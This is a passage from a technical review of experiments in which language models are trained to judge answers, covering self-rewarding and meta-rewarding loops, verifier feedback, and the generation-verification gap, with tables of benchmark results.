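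Imitating critiques did not help in the experiments with images. Wang, Li and colleagues tried supervised training on judgments with explanations by GPT, and the overall average stayed between 53.6 and 54.4, against 54.3 before training. Rewarding the model for reaching correct verdicts itself worked better. GPT's explanations assessed answers on a fixed list of criteria, whereas a useful critique of a maths solution has to work through the mathematics. This difference fits the idea that judging helps most when it gives the model practice at the task.

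Another confound, separate from the use of outside solutions, is that this kind of reinforcement learning may improve models even when the rewards are spurious, as it did in earlier work cited by Duo and colleagues. Random labels in *VeriThinker* and the format-only control for images help to rule that out in those experiments, but the main comparisons in the two maths studies with written verdicts include no such control. Rewarding verdicts at random in those studies would show how much of the improvement depends on judging correctly.

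### When a better judge is only a stricter one

Judge training can make a model's verdicts more accurate without teaching it much about the subject. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 3,000 proofs that people had graded. They tested it on 204 proofs from recent competitions, taking the majority of five verdicts on each. Training raised the share of accepted proofs that were correct from 23% to 54%, and the model still accepted about 95% of the correct proofs.

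The next test used solutions to 19 hard problems with numerical answers, and half of the solutions had the right answer. Among the solutions the model accepted, the share with the right answer rose only from 60% to 63%, within the normal variation between runs. The share of right answers that it accepted fell from 67% to 17%. These figures imply that its overall acceptance rate fell from about 56% to about 14%. Some of the new rejections may have been justified, since a solution can reach the right number by a faulty argument.

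Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that the model mostly became better calibrated and learned to notice features of poor proofs, such as missing justifications, without getting much better at mathematical reasoning. They did not test whether it wrote better proofs. If their explanation is right, the model gained little mathematical skill that could transfer to writing them.

Graded proofs can also contain shortcuts. The researchers wrote a rule that rejected any proof about a triangle and accepted any other proof that contained a line of three hyphens. The rule was right 65% of the time, more often than GPT-4.1, because models tended to get geometry wrong and the OpenAI models that wrote the best proofs often separated sections with hyphens.

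The two maths studies with written verdicts balanced right and wrong answers, which guards against some of these shortcuts. Duo and colleagues balanced them for each problem, so their judge could not predict the verdict from the topic alone. If one of the two models that wrote the solutions was right more often, the judge might still have learned to recognise which model wrote each one.

### Combining judging with generation

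Developers do not have to choose between the two kinds of training. Chen, Wang and colleagues compared several ways of combining them, with these average accuracies:

| Training schedule | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation only | 20.2% | 28.5% | 38.9% |
| Judging only | 21.7% | 29.5% | 38.4% |
| Both in every step | 21.1% | 28.5% | 37.2% |
| Judging for 400 steps, then generation for 600 | 21.6% | 29.1% | 38.7% |
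| Alternating phases | 22.7% | 29.4% | 40.3% |

Alternating was better than generation training alone at every size, by 0.9 to 2.5 points. Training to judge first and then to generate was no better than generation training alone at 7B, and at the smaller sizes it was slightly worse than judging alone. In Duo and colleagues' work, by contrast, adding a generation stage after judging raised the maths score by 3.9 points. Their model was larger and their training procedure was different, so the reason for the discrepancy is unclear.

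For images, Wang, Li and colleagues found that the reverse order worked best, with generation training first and judge training second. This order averaged 57.5 on the tests of answering, compared with 56.5 for judging followed by generation and 55.5 for a mixture. Ending with judge training also made the model a better judge, with a score of 64.9 against 62.9.

Replacing a small share of the generation examples with judging examples improved programming scores, even though training on judging alone did not. When Ruan and colleagues replaced 20% of the examples, the 4B model's average rose from 45.7 to 47.2, and the 8B model's from 49.8 to 51.5. With half replaced, the 4B model scored 46.2. The 20% mixture also raised the 4B model's average on four kinds of logic puzzle from 48.8 to 52.8.

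The researchers had that model write ten programs for each problem, judge each one 64 times and submit the one it accepted most often. This did not improve its score. They think judge training helps the model reason more thoroughly before it commits to an answer, rather than assess a finished one.

In all four studies, at least one combined schedule was better than generation training alone, but the best schedule differed between studies. Trying several schedules and reporting the best one makes combinations look somewhat better than they are.

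### Does learning to generate improve judging?

Chen, Wang and colleagues argue that transfer runs in only one direction, so that learning to generate does not make a model a better judge. Their training curves for the 1.5B model support this when it judges its own answers. They also had all three models judge solutions by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and those results are less clear:

| Model size | Verdict accuracy, untrained | After generation training | After judge-only training |
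|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Generation training barely changed verdict accuracy at 1.5B and lowered it at 3B. At 7B, however, it raised accuracy by 4.38 points, nearly as much as the 5.04 points from judge-only training, so the general claim does not hold for the largest model tested. Results from three sizes are too few and too inconsistent to show that generation training helps judging more as models grow. Verdict accuracy can also change because a model becomes more or less lenient, as with the graded proofs.

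Comparisons across models suggest that judging and solving are related skills. In *VeriThinker*, the three reasoning models ranked in the same order for judging accuracy as for solving accuracy. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) also found that judging accuracy generally rises with solving accuracy, but that stronger models become less useful for checking their own solutions and more useful for checking those of other model families. A likely reason is that a strong model also judges its remaining errors to be correct. If so, generation training could improve a model's verdicts on other models' work without improving its verdicts on its own.

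Training a model to generate can also make it worse at judging. In the image experiments, generation training lowered the average score on the two judging tests from 61.3 to 57.2. Three models that other developers trained from the same base scored between 32.3 and 59.8.

For simple facts, the ability to judge seems to come first. *The Future of Facts* fine-tuned models from four families on invented facts and tracked how well they could recognise and produce them during training. The models could reliably recognise a fact as correct before they could produce it, and later training on other material weakened recognition less than recall. A model taught a new version of a fact sometimes accepted both the old and new answers as correct.

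## Models that train on their own judgments

Training a model just to judge responses improves the responses it writes only if the skill carries over through shared weights. The model's judgments can affect its responses more directly if they become training labels. The model writes several responses to a prompt, judges them, and trains to make the ones it preferred more likely. This loop needs few or no human labels, but any error in the model's judgments becomes an error in its training data.

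### Self-rewarding training

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on two small sets of examples: 3,200 prompts with good human-written responses, and 1,630 judgments of responses, each with a short justification and a score out of five. A fine-tuned model wrote the judgments, and the researchers kept those whose scores ranked responses in the same order as people had.

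Each round of the loop then had four steps:

1. A separate, fixed model wrote new prompts.
2. The current model wrote four responses to each prompt.
3. The same model scored each response three times, and a program averaged the scores.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses became a preference pair for DPO.

The table compares the models as judges, by how often they ranked two responses in the same order as people, and as writers:

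| Model | Agreement with human rankings | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on responses only | 65.1% | (not reported) |
| Fine-tuned on responses and judging | 78.7% | 9.9% |
| After one round of the loop | 80.4% | 15.4% |
| After two rounds | 81.7% | 20.4% |

Imitating the judging examples made the model a much better judge but did not improve its answers. In direct comparisons, the model trained with judging examples won 30.5% of the time and the model trained without them won 30.9%, with the rest tied. Its answers improved sharply once it trained on labels from its own judgments. After one round, it beat its previous version in 55.5% of comparisons and lost in 11.7%. In this experiment, judging improved the answers through the labels, with no visible transfer through shared weights. However, imitating 1,630 examples is a weaker test of transfer than the reinforcement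 learning on verdicts in the judge-only studies.

The model's judging also improved by three points over the two rounds, although the loop added no new judging examples. Yuan and colleagues suspect that it became a better judge because it became better at following instructions in general. The test had only 541 examples, so some of this small rise could be due to chance.

The gains in writing may also be smaller than they look, because the average response more than doubled in length over the two rounds and model judges such as GPT-4 tend to favour long responses. When the researchers compared responses to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written them, later versions again did better.

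Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 60.3% to 57.7% over the two rounds. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the loop mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) tries to adapt the loop to mathematics by having the model judge each step of a solution.

### Training the judge as well

The preference pairs in self-rewarding training contain only answers, so nothing trains the judge directly. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds pairs of judgments. In each round, Llama-3-8B-Instruct writes seven responses to each prompt and eleven judgments of each response. The same model then acts as a "meta-judge" for the response whose scores vary most, comparing that response's judgments two at a time and choosing the more accurate one. The judgments with the best and worst records form a preference pair for DPO.

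The researchers ran four rounds and included judgment pairs in the first two. For comparison, they ran the same loop without judgment pairs. Both versions favoured shorter responses when scores were close, to stop answers from growing longer. The win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted for length, were:

| Round | Without judgment pairs | With judgment pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 25.5% | 25.5% |
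| 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% |
| 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% |
| 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% |

The paper reports that the model's judging improved along with its generation. Training the model to judge seems to have helped it write, but the size of the benefit is uncertain because the lead was only 0.6 points after the third round and 4.0 after the fourth. The final score was slightly higher than the 38.8% from a similar method that used an external reward model trained on a large set of human and GPT-4 judgments.

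The meta-judge has no outside evidence about which judgment is right. Its choices can still be useful if the model is better at comparing two written judgments than at writing a good one.

### Using the model's probabilities as the judge

A developer can also run the loop without asking for written verdicts. After one round of DPO, the model assigns an implicit reward to any response, and this reward can rank the model's new samples. It is easy to work out what would happen if training were exact. The first round gives the policy π₁ ∝ π_ref × e^(r/β), whose implicit reward is r apart from a constant for each prompt. Using that reward again, with π₁ as the new reference model, gives

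π₂(y | x) ∝ π₁(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × e^(2r(x, y)/β)

A single round with half the β would have produced the same policy. Suppose the original model writes two responses equally often and the reward for one is 0.1 higher. With β = 0.1, the odds in its favour become 2.7 to 1 after the first round and 7.4 to 1 after the second. The second round strengthens the policy's existing preferences without adding new ones.

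Real training is not exact, so a second round can still help by covering text that the original pairs left out. The benefit depends on how well the implicit reward judges that text. In Lin and colleagues' experiment with iterative DPO, labels from the implicit reward improved the model's writing much less than labels from an explicit reward model did.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a loop with an even simpler reward, the log probability of the response under the current policy. Unlike the implicit reward, it doesn't compare the policy with an earlier model. The loss pushes the policy to change each response's log probability in proportion to its current value. In the simplest case, this squares every probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. A model that answers a question correctly 60% of the time and gives one particular wrong answer 40% of the time would become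 69% correct. If those percentages were swapped, it would fall from 40% correct to 31%. The loop therefore helps only where good answers are already more probable than bad ones.

A model's written verdicts and its probabilities can favour different responses. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) argues that self-rewarding works better when the model's different ways of judging responses agree.

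### Training with a verifier's feedback

A judge can also influence training by giving the generator advice, without setting any rewards. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) used this approach on hard maths problems. Their verifier is a language model that reads a solution, accepts or rejects it, and explains what is wrong. The generator then revises its solution using that feedback.

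The method is based on the observation that a model often can't find the flaw in a plausible solution by itself but can find it when it also sees a correct solution. Two copies of Qwen3-8B, a teacher and a student, therefore judge the same attempts, but only the teacher sees a reference solution. Training moves the student's token probabilities towards the teacher's and rewards the student for correct verdicts. After training, the student can judge without reference solutions.

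The researchers then froze this verifier and used it to train a generator that had stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning. The generator wrote a solution, revised it in response to the verifier's feedback, and earned a reward only if its final answer matched the known one. The verifier's judgment entered the training only as text in the prompt.

Although the reward depended on the final revision, the generator's first attempts also improved. First-attempt accuracy rose from 10.7% to 14.7% on problems that the original Qwen3-8B had never solved in 32 attempts, and from 36.7% to 47.7% on problems it had solved less than 20% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning for the same number of extra steps gave no improvement.

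Most of this gain did not require a trained verifier. The table shows average accuracy across the two problem sets for different ways of continuing the training:

| Further training | First attempt | After up to 20 rounds of feedback |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7% | 30.4% |
| Completing half-finished reference solutions | 29.1% | 38.5% |
| Revising with the generator's own feedback | 29.8% | 39.4% |
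| Revising with the trained verifier's feedback | 31.2% | 43.3% |

The generator gained 6.1 points with its own feedback and 7.5 with the trained verifier's, so practice at revising seems to matter more for first attempts than the quality of the feedback. This is probably because the generator learns little from a problem if every first attempt fails, whereas a successful revision earns a reward. The trained verifier made a larger difference when it was also available during the test.

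In tests with a fixed generator, training the verifier only on verdict accuracy made it slightly better at guiding revisions, while training it on the teacher's feedback as well roughly doubled the final accuracy. Wu and Raghunathan also tried having GPT-5.2 grade the verifier's feedback, much like a meta-judge, and found that this had little effect.

### Learning preferences and responses together

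Most recent experiments use problems with known answers, but in *Beyond Reward Scoring* (October 2026), Zou, Hong and colleagues used 39,369 human preference pairs to train models that answer questions about images. They started with two copies of the same Qwen3-VL model, a Generator and a Critic, and updated both during training.

For each pair, the Critic writes a critique and chooses the better response. The Generator reads the critique and makes its own choice, and the Critic then revises its choice. The Critic and the Generator earn a reward for each choice that matches the human label. If the Generator's choice and the Critic's revised choice are both correct, the Generator tries to improve on the preferred response. The Critic compares the new response with the old one, without knowing which is which, and its choice determines the Generator's reward. The Generator can therefore benefit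 from its own practice at judging and from the Critic's choices.

The Generator's judging accuracy rose by 8.1 points at 2 billion parameters, 3.3 at 4 billion and 4.8 at 8 billion. The next table shows average scores on eight measures of the models' own answers:

| Model size | Untrained | DPO | PPO | GRPO | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 56.9 | 60.4 | 59.2 | 61.3 | 59.3 |
| 4B | 70.9 | 70.7 | 72.0 | 70.5 | 73.3 |
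| 8B | 72.9 | 73.4 | 74.7 | 71.3 | 76.4 |

Joint training produced the best responses at the two larger sizes. At 2B, where judging improved most, DPO and GRPO produced better ones. Better judging did not reliably come with better answers at 4B either. The PPO and GRPO models of that size judged preferences more accurately than the jointly trained model but wrote worse responses. Raising judging's share of the Generator's loss from a quarter to half increased the model's judging accuracy by 1.5 points but made its answers improve less.

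Zou and colleagues also had a single 4B model play both roles. It judged almost as well as the separate Generator, with 72.5% accuracy against 72.7%, but its answers improved by only 0.4 points instead of 2.4. They conclude that separate models can specialise better. Another possible explanation is that a model approves its own new answers too readily.

The main experiments include no Generator trained to improve responses but not to judge them, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from learning to judge.

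### When a model can learn from its own verdicts

A model can learn from its own verdicts only if the responses it approves are better, on average, than the responses it writes. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turn this condition into a measurable quantity. For a generator f and a judge g,

gap(f, g) = average quality of f's responses after selection by g − average quality of all f's responses

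Suppose a model answers a maths problem 100 times and is right 40 times. It then judges its own answers, accepting 32 of the right ones and 18 of the wrong ones. Of the 50 accepted answers, 64% are right, compared with 40% of all its answers, so the gap is 24 points. If the model learns to reproduce the accepted answers, its accuracy should rise to about 64%. If it had accepted 80% of both the right and the wrong answers, only 40% of the accepted answers would have been right, and the gap would have been zero.

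High verdict accuracy does not guarantee a positive gap, because a model that is usually right can score well by accepting everything.

Song and colleagues call this quantity the generation-verification gap. That name also refers to a property of tasks, but this quantity depends on the model as well, so "evaluation-generation gap" is a clearer name for the model's own advantage as a judge.

The difference matters because a model may be unable to use a simple checking procedure. Song and colleagues measured the gap for Qwen-2 models on trivia questions and on small Sudoku puzzles with four rows and four columns:

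| Model size | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gap | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 13.9% | 0.0 points | 0.6% | 0.0 points |
| 7B | 29.1% | 0.8 points | 2.1% | −0.1 points |
| 72B | 41.5% | 0.3 points | 8.8% | 17.0 points |

A finished Sudoku is easy to check in principle, but only the largest model's judgments were useful. Using them to select among its answers nearly tripled its accuracy, to about 26%. On trivia, checking an answer requires much the same knowledge as giving it, and even the largest model gained almost nothing.

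Small models also failed to benefit in mathematics. The gap was zero or negative for Llama 2 7B and several smaller models with nearly every way of asking for a verdict. Selection removed a larger share of the remaining errors with larger models, if they reasoned before giving a score.

### How the gap varies across newer models and tasks

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* calculates a similar quantity, called verifier gain, for 37 models on nine benchmarks. Verifier gain is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the generator's accuracy (64% − 40% in the example above). The gain was smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when they checked answers from a different family of models.

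Recent reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking their own work, probably in part because they already check it while solving the problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of those from DeepSeek's reasoning models, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. Judges were also more likely to accept wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own. *Mind the Gap* found that the gain from self-checking grew with model size, but it measured older models that had not been trained to follow instructions.

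Gains were larger for mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles than for questions about specialised or everyday knowledge. They were also smaller for matrix multiplication, probably because checking the product is no easier than computing it.

Facts are a more complicated case. *The Future of Facts* asked newer models for past stock index values, basketball scores and lottery numbers, and separately asked them to check correct and altered versions. Guessing would get 50% of the checking questions right:

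| Model | Accuracy when producing the fact | Accuracy when checking it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 67% |
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 73% |
| GPT 5.4 Nano | 0% | 39% |

The gap was widest for facts with moderate coverage in the training data. Models did both tasks poorly on the most obscure facts and well on the most familiar ones. The paper suggests that the trivia questions in *Mind the Gap* showed no gap because the models had seen those facts often enough. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the study's low trivia accuracy, which was only 41.5% for the largest Qwen-2 model.

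Another explanation is that the two studies used different kinds of wrong answers. *The Future of Facts* made them by altering correct ones, but a model that trains on its own judgments has to catch its own mistakes. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 produced the right score 50% of the time, accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of altered ones. If it judged its own answers at those rates, keeping only the ones it accepted would raise accuracy from 50% to 87%. But it would probably catch fewer of its own mistakes, because those scores were plausible enough for it to write.

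Models can also be better at generating answers than at judging them. The models that still accepted an outdated fact after learning its replacement had already switched to generating the new answer. A training loop that relied on their judgments could let outdated answers back into the data. The newer models had a similar weakness with music charts. They were less likely to reject a song that had held the given position in a neighbouring week than a random top-ten song. The paper also cites earlier work on a "generative AI paradox", in which models are better at producing some kinds of output than at judging them.

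### Why gains shrink over repeated rounds

The example with 40 right answers out of 100 also shows why a second round may help less than the first. After one round, about 64% of the answers are right. If the judge still accepted 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, further rounds would raise accuracy to 83% and then 93%. But the judge has already accepted the wrong answers that remain. If it accepts every answer again, right or wrong, the gap between its two acceptance rates is zero and accuracy stays at 64%.

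Experiments on GSM8K were close to the second case. Song and colleagues trained four Qwen-1.5 models, from 7 to 72 billion parameters, on answers the models had judged correct themselves. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds at every size. Part of the first-round improvement came from learning the required answer format, so the smaller models learned less from their judgments than the rise in accuracy suggests.

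The 7B model's answers also became less varied. Training raised its chance of producing at least one correct answer in a few attempts, but lowered that chance in many attempts. The judge may have rejected rare but correct answers, leaving the model with the same wrong answer each time.

Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, ran five rounds with Qwen3-4B-Thinking and varied which solutions the model trained on. GSM8K accuracy was:

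| Solutions kept for training | Start | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per problem, at random | 80.5% | 82.1% | 78.1% | 73.2% |
| Those with the model's most common answer | 80.5% | 84.0% | 86.1% | 85.1% |
| Those with the known correct answer | 80.5% | 84.8% | 86.6% | 85.8% |
| Those that also passed checks on their steps | 80.5% | 84.2% | 88.2% | 91.0% |

Training on unselected answers eventually made the model worse. Choosing the most common answer among the model's own samples worked almost as well as using the known answers, but with both methods accuracy stopped improving after about three rounds. It kept rising only when a program also recomputed the arithmetic and checked the steps for inconsistencies. These checks rejected about a third of the solutions with correct answers.

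Zhang's result suggests that better selection can keep the loop useful for longer, but the extra information came from outside the model. The test also limited responses to 2,048 tokens, which is short for a reasoning model, so some of the gain may have come from learning to finish within that limit.

Self-training has limits even with a perfect checker. In *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, Strozzi (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write short programs that transform text, keeping only programs that an exact checker confirmed. On the easier tasks, the first round raised the share solved within eight attempts by 6.4 points and the second by 2.3. On harder tasks, the gains were 3.2 and 3.9 points.

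In all four training runs, the trained model solved more tasks than the base model when each had eight attempts, but the base model solved more when each had 64. Self-training made correct programs more frequent on some tasks without extending the range of tasks the model could solve. Strozzi cites a contrary result from much longer reinforcement learning, in which a model learned to solve problems that its base model had never solved.
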